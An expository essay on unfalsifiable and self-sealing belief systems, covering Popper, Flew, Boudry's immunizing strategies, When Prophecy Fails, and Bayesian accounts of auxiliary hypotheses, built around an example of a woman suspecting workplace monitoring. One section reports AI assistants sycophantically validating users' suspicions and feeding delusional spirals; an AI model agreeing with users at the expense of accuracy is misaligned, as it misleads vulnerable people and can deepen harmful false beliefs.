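# Unfalsifiable belief frameworks and how AI assistants can reinforce or test them

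## What it means for a belief to be closed to evidence

A belief is closed to evidence when the person who holds it interprets every outcome as fitting it, including outcomes that an outsider would take as evidence against it. Philosophers of science have argued about such beliefs for about a century, mostly while trying to distinguish science from pseudoscience. Since 2025, companies that build AI assistants have also been concerned with these beliefs, because an assistant that always agrees with a user can strengthen them.

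Suppose Dana suspects that her employer secretly reads her private messages. She has some reason to, because some employers do monitor their staff, and her manager has twice brought up something she had mentioned only in a chat with a friend. After she complains, the company hires an outside firm to examine her laptop, her phone and the office network. The firm finds no monitoring, and Dana concludes from its report that the monitoring is well hidden.

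Dana could be right. Auditors miss things, and anyone who secretly reads other people's messages has a reason to hide it. But a report of monitoring would have confirmed her suspicion, and the report of no monitoring left it unchanged or perhaps raised it a little. If neither result could have lowered her confidence, she was not treating the audit as a test.

### Risky predictions

The best-known account of what goes wrong when a belief is closed to evidence is in the philosopher Karl Popper's *Science* (1962), which he gave as a lecture at Cambridge in 1953. In 1919, Popper was helping with social work among children under Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked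 how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

The point of the joke is that if Adler had read each of his thousand cases in the light of his theory and then counted it as a confirmation, the cases showed only that he could read them that way. Popper illustrated this with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that the theory would fail to explain, which its admirers took as its great strength but he came to see as its weakness.

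Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars seen close to the sun should appear slightly shifted away from it. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse and compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the shift. The riskiness of the prediction impressed Popper, because a clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift.

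Popper turned the contrast into a criterion, falsifiability. A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he defined a falsifiable theory more exactly as one that is inconsistent with some conceivable statements about particular events, which he called the theory's potential falsifiers. They need not be true. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), he gave the example of the theory that all swans are white, which conflicts with the statement that a black swan stood before a certain statue in Vienna on a May morning in 1934. No such swan stood there, but the theory is falsifiable because it rules one out. An unfalsifiable claim rules out no possible observation.

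Popper argued that evidence cannot support an unfalsifiable theory, however many observations its followers collect. He did not intend falsifiability as a test of truth or meaning. He thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths.

### The invisible gardener

A claim can also start out testable and gradually become untestable. *Theology & Falsification*, a 1950 paper by Antony Flew, illustrates this with a parable adapted from a tale by the philosopher John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing of flowers and weeds in the jungle. The Believer says that a gardener must tend it, and the Sceptic disagrees. They keep watch but see nobody. In case the gardener is invisible, they put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but they still detect nobody. The Believer now says that the gardener is also intangible,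 has no scent and doesn't feel electric shocks. The Sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, "or even from no gardener at all".

Flew called this "the death by a thousand qualifications". He argued that asserting that something is true means denying that it is false, so one way to find out what people are asserting is to ask what they would accept as evidence against it. If they would accept nothing, they are denying nothing and therefore asserting nothing.

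This goes further than Popper, who allowed that an unfalsifiable statement may be meaningful and even important. R. M. Hare, the first philosopher to reply to Flew, suggested that religious sentences do not state facts but express something more like a general attitude, which he called a "blik". Even if he is right about religion, his reply does not help Dana, because she means her claim as a statement of fact about her employer.

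She could retreat step by step, as in the explorers' story. Suppose she first suspects a program on her laptop and then, after the audit, a chip inside it, where the auditors did not look. Someone could still open the laptop and check, so part of the original claim survives, and Flew was clear that people usually stop qualifying a claim before it is empty. But if she ends up believing in monitoring that leaves no trace on any device, that no colleague will ever admit to and that never affects how anyone treats her, it is hard to say what she is still afraid of.

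### A claim, a framework and a person

People use "unfalsifiable" for at least three conditions that are easy to confuse. A claim may rule out nothing, a framework may be able to accommodate any result, or a person may refuse to revise a belief.

Whether a claim rules anything out depends on its content, not on who makes it or how open-minded they are. One of Popper's examples is the view that all human actions are selfish. If someone points to an act of sacrifice, a defender of this view can always suppose a selfish motive behind it. Another is the statement that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. A single success could prove it, but no failure refutes it, since the performers may have unknowingly left out some detail. "Somebody is watching me somehow" has the same form.

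A belief framework protects a central hypothesis, which may itself be testable. But that hypothesis usually yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that link it to what one expects to observe. "My employer reads my messages" does not by itself imply that an audit will find anything. One must also assume that the auditors were competent and honest, and that they looked in the right places. If the audit finds nothing, the believer can give up one of these assumptions and keep the central hypothesis. Popper accepted that such a rescue is always possible, in physics as in any other field. He therefore distinguished two senses of "falsifiable". In the first, which is a matter of logic, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In the second, it is falsifiable if an actual observation could prove it false conclusively, which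 he thought could never happen.

So one cannot identify a closed framework from its sentences alone. *Falsifiability* states that the logical form of a system does not show whether it is open to refutation, and that one has to look at the methods its defenders apply to it. When defenders routinely rescue their beliefs, so that apparent counterevidence always counts as neutral or as support, the beliefs form a self-sealing framework. Defenders do this in many different ways, and the most familiar is to suspect a cover-up.

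People can still give up a belief even when they could rescue it from contrary evidence. Ernest Rutherford had accepted J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which positive charge fills the atom's whole volume. Then his students Geiger and Marsden shot alpha particles at very thin gold leaf, and roughly one in twenty thousand came back. Popper points out that this did not make Thomson's model logically impossible, but Rutherford gave it up anyway and proposed the nuclear atom. Popper also imagines someone who, when shown a swan that is not white, replies that it cannot be a swan, because swans are essentially white. The sentence "all swans are white" is testable, but this person refuses to count any bird as evidence against it.

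In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano (2021) defines a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief in which the believer takes the conspiracy itself as grounds for dismissing any counterevidence that could turn up in normal circumstances. The same explanation can therefore be a conspiracy theory for one person and an ordinary hypothesis for another. Someone might believe that drug companies hide acupuncture's power to cure most common diseases, but begin to doubt it when acupuncture fails to cure their flu. Their belief may be badly mistaken, but it is not insulated from evidence. The definition specifies normal circumstances because nearly anyone might change their mind if faced with a time machine or an all-knowing oracle, and a willingness to do so only then shows little openness to evidence.

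Popper may have blurred these distinctions himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports Adolf Grünbaum's objection that Freud's theory is testable and that Popper invented the drowning-child case without looking at Freud's clinical writings. Freud had said that phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his account of anxiety neurosis. He also traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, which on Grünbaum's reading implies that paranoia should become rarer as social sanctions against same-sex relationships loosen. These examples are fairly persuasive, and if Grünbaum is right, any immunity to evidence came from how some analysts defended the theory, and Popper mistakenly attributed it to the theory's content.

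Dana's original claim is testable. It concerns a particular employer, particular messages and a limited period, and a complete record of everyone who opened those messages could contradict it. She may still hold the claim in a way that no evidence could change, but one rescue is not enough to show that. Popper argued that anyone who presents a theory as empirical should be able to say under what conditions they would regard it as falsified. If asked, Dana might say that she would accept an inspection by a firm she chose. If she can't think of any such condition, a better audit will not change her mind.

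### How much a clean audit should count

An audit that might have missed something does not refute her suspicion outright. It can still count against it, and probability theory gives a way to say by how much. Write H for the hypothesis that the employer reads her messages and E for the evidence, here a clean audit. The probability that Dana gives to H before the audit is her prior, and the probability she gives it afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

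P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for "not H". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

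Suppose Dana starts with a 20% probability that there is monitoring, or odds of 1 to 4. The auditors would miss real monitoring 30% of the time. If there were none, they would give a clean report 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is therefore 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, which lowers her odds to 1 to 12 and her probability to about 8%. Had the auditors reported monitoring, the ratio would have been 0.7 / 0.1, and her probability should have risen to about 64%.

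The auditors might have missed the monitoring, but the calculation already includes that possibility. For a clean report to leave Dana at exactly 20%, the likelihood ratio has to be 1, meaning the auditors would be just as likely to give a clean report with monitoring in place as without it. Napolitano notes that the only other way for a rational person to stay unmoved is to have been certain from the start. Dana does not say she is certain, so she is committed to a fairly strong view about the auditors. She could check that view, for instance by asking how often the firm has found monitoring software that a client had planted as a trial.

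### Bringing in an assistant

Suppose Dana describes all this to an AI assistant, and it replies that a clean report is just what a careful employer would arrange. The reply may reflect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Such agreement is poor evidence, as the odds form shows. If the assistant would agree with her nine times in ten whether or not her suspicion is true, the likelihood ratio of its agreement is 1. She has learned nothing about her employer, though she will probably feel that she has.

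Reports of serious harm made this issue urgent in 2025 and 2026. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which long chatbot conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. It also cites at least 14 deaths linked to such cases and five wrongful death suits. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on chatbot harms in September 2025. Just over a year later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These reports don't establish a rate, and the cases appear to be rare. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre where 61% of the cases involved people in a first episode of psychosis. That figure alone cannot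 separate what the chatbot caused from what was already under way.

Researchers call the pattern a delusional spiral, meaning a conversation or series of conversations in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. The term is hard to apply from inside the conversation, where it may be unclear whether the belief is false. Dana's employer may really be reading her messages, and a transcript of her growing confidence would look much the same whether or not they are.

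Dana needs reality testing, which means checking a belief against evidence that does not depend on the belief or on the conversation about it. Asking the assistant whether the auditors seemed thorough does not qualify, because it knows only what she has told it about them. A second inspection could qualify, provided that she writes down before the inspectors arrive which result would lower her confidence. Popper made the same demand of the psychoanalysts, who in his view had never agreed on which observations would count as a refutation.

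## How a belief system turns contrary evidence into support

Dana concluded from the clean audit that her employer was good at hiding the monitoring. This followed from what she already suspected, that the company was acting in secret, because people who act in secret hide what they do. If she had instead objected that the audit firm had a poor reputation, she would have been adding a separate argument, which she could later withdraw without changing what she believes about her employer.

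The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman have a name for each kind of reply. Boudry's doctoral thesis *Here be Dragons* (2011), which includes their joint paper, defines an immunizing strategy as an argument that defenders bring in from outside a belief system and that makes the system more or less invulnerable to criticism or evidence. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the system itself. The complaint about the firm's reputation would be an immunizing strategy, and Dana's inference from secrecy is a defence mechanism.

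Boudry concedes that a theory can be hard to tell apart from the excuses its defenders make. Parapsychologists, who study supposed powers such as telepathy, often explain failed experiments by saying that these powers are elusive. Some of them regard elusiveness as a central part of their theory, though a critic may consider it an excuse. Repetition can also turn an excuse into doctrine. This complicates Grünbaum's defence of Freud, which depends on separating the theory from the habits of the analysts who defended it. Boudry doubts that anyone has the authority to decide what belongs to the theory.

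Boudry and Braeckman distinguish five types of device: moving targets, postdiction, invisible escape clauses, changes to the rules of debate, and conspiracy thinking.

### Claims that change their meaning

A moving target is a claim whose meaning shifts when evidence counts against it. Sometimes the wording is vague from the start. Most horoscopes, for example, can be read specifically or metaphorically. If an event fits a specific reading, people assume the astrologer meant that. If no event fits, they fall back on a vaguer reading, so they remember the successful predictions and don't notice the failed ones.

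Other claims start out precise, and their defenders weaken them after they fail. Jehovah's Witnesses expected the Second Coming of Christ in 1873–74. When nobody saw him, they argued that he had returned on time as an invisible spirit. They kept the date but gave up the only part of the prediction that anyone could have observed. Freud had insisted that every neurosis came from repressed sexual desire, or libido. The breakdowns of soldiers in the First World War did not fit this well, so he stretched "libido" to cover a general kind of self-love. He could still trace every neurosis to libido, but the claim was now much less specific.

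The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compares a more persistent version of this retreat to a medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey is open land that is pleasant to occupy but hard to defend, so its occupants withdraw to a stone tower, the motte, when attacked. In an argument, the bailey is an exciting claim and the motte is a modest one that few people would dispute. Someone who retreats to the modest claim and stays there has changed their mind, but returning to the exciting claim once the critic has gone is dishonest, or at least confused.

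Boudry finds this pattern in the work of Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design. Behe calls a biological system irreducibly complex if it stops working when it loses any one part. He argued that natural selection could not have built such a system, because an earlier version missing a part would not have worked. But evolution often works indirectly, adapting a system that used to do something else. When critics point this out, Behe falls back on the observation that some biological systems stop working when they lose a part, which is true and compatible with evolutionary theory. He then continues to use the term as if it posed a major problem for the theory.

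### Causes that appear only after the result

In postdiction, believers infer a hidden cause from the outcome it is supposed to explain. For example, a healer may perform a ritual to drive out evil spirits. If the patient recovers, believers conclude that the ritual was genuine. If the patient stays ill, they conclude that the healer made a mistake or that some other force interfered. Since they judge the ritual by its outcome, no genuine ritual can fail. The reasoning becomes fully circular when they also decide whether the spirits have left by asking whether the ritual was genuine.

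A water diviner once told James Randi, a magician who investigated paranormal claims, that he ignored his failures because his powers were not working on those occasions. He said he counted only the times when he was really divining, so he could not score below 100%. Freud's theory had a similar gap. He held that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as neurotic patients, so the wishes alone could not explain who fell ill. He attributed the difference to the quantity of libido, but admitted that he could postulate this quantity only after the illness had appeared.

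An invisible escape clause is an undetectable factor that defenders of a belief invoke when a prediction fails. For example, when a forecast based on a client's birth date fails, an astrologer may add that the stars at conception matter too, and hardly anyone knows when they were conceived. Some parapsychologists claim that sceptics give off a negative force that cancels psychic powers, and others claim that procedural errors help to activate the powers. Together, these claims imply that the best results will come from careless experiments with no sceptics present. We would expect the same pattern if psychic powers did not exist and the successes came from mistakes and trickery, so the experiments can no longer favour the psychic explanation.

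The types overlap. Boudry uses Freud's quantity of libido to illustrate both postdiction and escape clauses.

### Rejecting the test

Some defenders of a belief object to the method that produced a contrary result. A randomised trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not. Some advocates of homeopathy reply that every patient is unique, so it makes no sense to group patients and compare averages. To anyone who accepts this, a negative trial shows only that the researchers used the wrong method, so no trial can discredit the treatment. But the objection also undermines the case for homeopathy, because if no patient resembles another, one patient's recovery gives no reason to expect anyone else's.

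Boudry, following Shackel, sees an extreme form of this in postmodernist philosophers who regard all standards of rationality as equally valid social constructions. Any criticism of their position has to rely on some such standard, so they can dismiss it.

### Cover-ups and the motives of critics

Conspiracy theorists usually begin with details that contradict the official account of an event or that the account leaves unexplained. When later evidence supports the official account, they reply that competent conspirators would forge such evidence and bribe the witnesses. They therefore count both anomalies and the lack of them as support for the theory. Boudry compares this to the hollow-face illusion, in which people see a normal face bulging towards them whether they look at the outside or the inside of a mask.

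The same reasoning can explain why other people disagree. Freud wrote that his opponents resisted psychoanalysis because it threatened to expose their own repressed wishes, and that their intellectual objections were this resistance in disguise. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, told his staff that every attacker of the church turned out to be "reeking with crime" and feared discovery. Both men treated objections as symptoms of something wrong with the critic. Freud's version is a defence mechanism in the strict sense, because his model of the mind implies that people will resist it. The inference is still unsound, because a critic who is resisting may also be right.

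All five types are available to Dana:

| Type | What comes in | How Dana could reinterpret it | What she is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving target | Access records show that nobody opened her messages | By "reading my messages" she meant that the company keeps an eye on her | A claim that ordinary management would make true |
| Postdiction | Her manager mentions nothing private for two months | They read her messages only at certain times, and an odd remark shows when | Monitoring that she can detect only through coincidences |
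| Invisible escape clause | She plants a false story in a chat, and nobody reacts | The software can recognise bait | A program that works only when she is not testing for it |
| Changing the rules | Another firm offers to repeat the inspection | Technical tests cannot capture what she senses at work | A feeling that nobody else can check |
| Conspiracy thinking | A friend in the IT department denies it | Management told him to | A friend whose denial counts against him |

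### Epistemic black holes

*On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) uses its title term for belief systems that posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection and so sabotage any investigation into their existence. Such a theory predicts that investigators will find nothing if the agents merely hide, and that they will find evidence against the theory if the agents also deceive. Boudry and Hofhuis regard unfounded conspiracy theories as the most obvious examples, but they also include beliefs about witchcraft and Freudian psychoanalysis, where the evasive agents are unconscious forces that disguise themselves from the patient.

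Boudry's thesis gives some clearer examples. David Jacobs, a history professor who believes that aliens abduct people, says his evidence is weak because the aliens are skilled at clouding abductees' memories, implanting false ones and altering what potential witnesses perceive. Philip Gosse's *Omphalos* (1857) is the extreme case. Boudry associates it with the view that God forged all the geological evidence of an ancient earth to test people's faith. Every fossil and rock layer that points away from a recent creation then fits the hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts such evidence.

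People do sometimes conceal what they have done. A detective can reasonably explain missing fingerprints by supposing that the burglar wore gloves, because the broken window and empty safe are separate evidence of a burglary. In Dana's case, the clean audit cannot provide such evidence, so it has to come from the manager's two remarks. Philosophers disagree about whether and when it is irrational to keep such a hypothesis.

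Boudry and Hofhuis think the most important weakness of black holes is that they are arbitrary. If a lack of traces is evidence of secret monitoring by Dana's employer, it is equally evidence of monitoring by a competitor, a former partner or a foreign intelligence service, because each of them would also want to stay hidden. Rival versions therefore multiply, and nobody can settle which is correct.

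### How defences accumulate without a designer

Boudry writes of "strategies" and "manoeuvres" that protect such systems from criticism, but he warns that believers need not deliberate about them, even though the systems can look cleverly planned. *What makes weird beliefs thrive?* (Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci, 2014) offers an evolutionary explanation, in which beliefs are variants that compete for people's attention and assent. In science, experiments, peer review and rivalry between researchers make evidence a strong influence on which variants survive. To spread, a pseudoscience instead has to appeal to human minds, look like science and cope with its lack of supporting evidence.

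Defences may build up as people retell a belief. Many people tell slightly different versions, and some versions happen to include a reason why sceptics see nothing. When a prediction fails or a critic appears, believers tend to abandon the versions that have no answer and repeat the ones that do. After this has happened enough times, most of the remaining versions have an answer, although each person only passed on what they found convincing. Phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals character, lost most of its followers as contrary evidence accumulated, while astrology has lasted for millennia.

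Belief in evasive agents may also have an initial advantage, because people readily suspect that such agents exist. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, uses the evolutionary psychologist Randolph Nesse's comparison with smoke detectors. Missing a real plot was more dangerous to our ancestors than imagining a false one, just as missing a fire is worse than a false alarm. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who erred towards suspicion, within limits.

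European witch trials show how a belief can even produce its own evidence. *'Viral' Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) analyses the persecutions as a case of cultural evolution. As Nautilus' *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral* describes its argument, courts treated naming other witches as evidence of being a witch, and interrogators often used torture. The accused named others, whose trials produced more names. To anyone who believed in a secret network of witches, each round of trials seemed to uncover more of it.

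Hofhuis and Boudry acknowledge that Darwinian accounts of culture are contentious, and that some critics consider them a fancy redescription of what historians already knew. The objection has some force, because a belief may survive by explaining away failures, but also because of a charismatic founder, a favourable political climate or newspaper coverage, all of which Boudry and his colleagues list as influences. It is hard to tell from the surviving beliefs alone how much their defences against contrary evidence helped them last.

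### Why untestable beliefs appeal to people

Experiments can test whether untestability itself attracts people. In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) proposed that an untestable belief gives believers an "offensive" advantage, the freedom to hold it more strongly, and a "defensive" one, the ability to protect it under attack. Friesen and Campbell's summary of the work describes four experiments with 575 participants in total.

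*Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (Rees, 2014) describes an experiment on religion with 103 American adults. The researchers told some participants that belief in God would always be untestable and others that science might one day be able to investigate it. Among highly religious participants, those told it would always be untestable afterwards reported stronger religious beliefs. In another experiment, the researchers reminded American adults that they could look up President Obama's performance on matters such as job creation online at any time. This made opinions of him less extreme, as his opponents softened their criticism and, to a lesser extent, his supporters softened their praise.

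The other two experiments threatened a belief and measured how people defended it. Religious participants read either a neutral passage or one arguing that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had removed society's need for God. They then rated the importance of various reasons for believing. Science on Religion reports that seven of the ten reasons were untestable, and that only those gained importance after the threat. One untestable reason was that people need God to live moral lives, whereas a reason based on archaeological evidence would be testable.

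In one study, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read a passage that either backed or undermined their position. People on both sides were more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the passage undermined their position. The British Psychological Society reports that they considered it a matter for evidence when the facts seemed to favour them. Treating same-sex marriage as a moral question is not obviously a mistake, but people's view of what kind of question it was depended on which passage they had read.

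Campbell and Friesen (2015), in *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, illustrate the pattern with an argument about vaccines. A parent cites a study linking vaccines to autism. When told that the study's author lost his medical licence and that later research found no link, the parent replies that parents have the right to decide anyway. The parent has changed the subject from whether vaccines cause autism to who has the right to decide, and research about autism has no bearing on that. This differs from the motte and bailey, in which the second claim is a weaker version of the first.

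The four experiments measured answers given shortly after people read a short text, and Friesen and Campbell's summary reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes shift towards untestable reasons under pressure, but they do not show that repeated shifts produce a closed framework over the years, an idea the researchers offered only as speculation.

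### The flood that did not come

For decades, the standard evidence on how believers respond when a prediction clearly fails was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, had predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The researchers and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a "Christmas message" saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world, and the believers eagerly took this news to the press. The researchers concluded that committed believers who support one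 another may respond to disproof by believing more firmly and recruiting more. A year later, Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, about the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs and how people reduce it.

Much of this account is wrong. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before the disappointment. In April 1954 Martin wrote down messages from space telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and her most active follower, wrote to editors about the prophecy that August. According to the book, apparently none of them published his letter, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September and a second letter in October. Kelly also quotes researchers' notes about recruiting on 18 and 19 December. These notes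 are weaker evidence because a first promised rescue had already failed by then, but the earlier material is enough to undermine the claim that recruiting began with the disappointment.

The researchers also helped cause the reaction they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first attempt to explain it and walked out, and Laughead followed. Outside, Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied at length that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and began to write the Christmas message. Riecken wrote in his notes that he had "precipitated" the scene in the house.

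The belief did not last either. The group promoted the Christmas message for a few days and soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin later taught for decades under the name Sister Thedra, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled neither defend the prophecy nor promote the Christmas message. Kelly concludes that the authors knew their central claims were false. He has put redacted copies of the archival material online so that others can check his judgement.

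Later researchers looked for the same effect and mostly did not find it. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group. Both groups had predicted catastrophes, and neither responded to the failed prediction with renewed conviction and recruiting. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies reduced recruitment. The Witnesses reinterpreted their prophecies and survived as a movement, so reinterpretation can preserve a belief without making it spread faster.

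Kelly's findings do not settle whether people resist disproof in general. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas argues that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after 1954. Kelly had already argued that the flood date did not test belief in UFOs. He is right, but the leaders' remarks to the magazine look more like the Witnesses' claim that Christ had returned invisibly than a plain admission of error. Martin and Laughead gave up their dated prediction but kept believing in messages from space, a belief that was not tied to any date.

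## What explaining away evidence costs in probability

When a prediction fails, we can deduce only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, where an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together but "does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. After the clean audit, Dana can therefore blame either her central hypothesis or the auxiliary hypothesis that the auditors would have noticed any monitoring.

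Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the standard example. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier tried the same move with Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed, but there is no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity precisely accounts for the shift without one, so this time Newton's theory was wrong.

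Le Verrier's two inferences had the same form, so form alone cannot distinguish good rescues of a theory from desperate ones. But people can often test an auxiliary hypothesis separately. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether an experiment made atoms give off particles. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that would indicate particles, and Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford, then showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that, because scientists can test auxiliaries separately, Duhem's thesis does not decisively refute Popper's account of science.

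### The price of one clean audit

Probability theory lets Dana divide the blame between her two hypotheses. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who derived it in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). Write h for the central hypothesis, a for the auxiliary and d for the unwelcome result, with a vertical bar for "given":

P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

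The formula assumes that d affects h only by refuting h and a together. In Dana's case, the report can't be clean if there is monitoring that the auditors would find, and is certain to be clean otherwise. So the auditors never raise a false alarm, unlike those in the earlier calculation.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. A clean report has probability 1 − P(a|h) if there is monitoring and 1 if there is none, so its likelihood ratio is 1 − P(a|h):

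posterior odds on h = prior odds on h × (1 − P(a|h))

The factor 1 − P(a|h) is the probability that the auxiliary is false if the central hypothesis is true. If Dana was sure that the auditors would catch any monitoring, the factor is 0 and a clean audit refutes her suspicion. If she thought they had little chance of catching it, the factor is close to 1 and a clean audit barely lowers her confidence in it.

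Suppose Dana is now much more suspicious and gives monitoring a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that real monitoring would leave traces for the auditors to find. A clean audit halves her odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. If the audit raised false alarms one time in ten, the probability would be 0.83 instead.

She is still fairly confident, but the audit also lowers her opinion of the auditors. If she gave them a 0.5 chance of being good enough, whether or not there was anything to find, that chance falls to 0.09 after the clean report. The report rules out the combination of monitoring and good auditors, and she had thought monitoring very likely. If she had also started at 0.5 on monitoring, both probabilities would have fallen to 0.33. In Gershman's terms, a strong prior shifts the blame to the auxiliary hypothesis, even without any wishful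 thinking.

Further audits that find nothing make it less probable that she is being monitored, but how much less depends on whether the audits could fail for the same reason. A second firm's audit is independent if the first firm missing real monitoring would not make the second more likely to miss it too. For example, one firm might inspect her devices while the other checks the records of who opened her account. If both run the same scanner on the same laptop, the second will miss any software that the first missed.

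| Clean audits | Probability of monitoring, if each audit is independent | Probability of monitoring, if all share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

A fourth clean, independent audit would lower Dana's probability to 0.36. She can reasonably keep her suspicion after one clean audit, and even after three it is slightly more likely than not to be true. But after three independent audits she cannot reasonably be as confident as she was at the start.

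### Why both results cannot raise a belief

Before the first audit, Dana can work out what each possible result would do to her belief. She expects a clean report with probability 0.55, made up of 0.45 for monitoring that the auditors miss and 0.10 for no monitoring at all. The other 0.45 is the chance that they find traces, which would make her certain. Weighting each posterior by the probability of the result gives:

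0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.90

This is her prior. The same equality holds for every hypothesis and every test, and goes by the name of conservation of expected evidence:

P(h) = P(d) × P(h|d) + P(not d) × P(h|not d)

The prior is an average of the two posteriors, so they can't both be higher than the prior. If finding traces would make Dana's suspicion more probable, not finding them must make it less probable. The drop can't be zero, but it may be small if the audit was very unlikely to find traces, even if finding them would have been decisive. If she expected to be more suspicious after either result, she would have no reason to wait for the audit before becoming more suspicious.

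A clean audit can feel like support for Dana's belief because it makes one version of that belief more likely. She initially gave a probability of 0.45 to monitoring that the auditors would find and 0.45 to monitoring that they would miss. The clean report rules out the first possibility and raises the second to 0.82, so she is right that *well-hidden* monitoring has become much more likely. But the total probability of monitoring has fallen from 0.90 to 0.82, which is easy to overlook.

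Dana might reply that her employer's monitoring would leave no trace. If she believed this before the audit, P(a|h) was 0 and a clean report leaves her probability at 0.9. But then the audit could not have supported her belief either, and she had no reason to ask for one. Taken literally, her claim also means that any spyware on her laptop must be somebody else's. If she adopts the claim only after seeing the report, her probability should still fall just as far, because she had given untraceable monitoring a probability of only 0.45 beforehand.

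Dana could become more suspicious after a clean audit without being inconsistent, but the assumptions needed are odd. Suppose she thinks an employer with something to hide would hire a compliant firm, which reports nothing 95% of the time. An innocent employer would hire an honest firm, which reports nothing 90% of the time and raises a false alarm otherwise. A clean report is then slightly more likely if there is monitoring, so it raises her probability of monitoring from 0.900 to about 0.905. But a report of spyware would lower that probability from 0.900 to 0.82. Dana holds these assumptions only if she would find such a report reassuring.

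### When it is rational to stand firm

Gershman uses the formula to argue that resisting evidence doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational. A rational person can keep a belief through many apparent refutations if they start with a strong prior and if a few likely auxiliary hypotheses predict the conflicting result almost with certainty.

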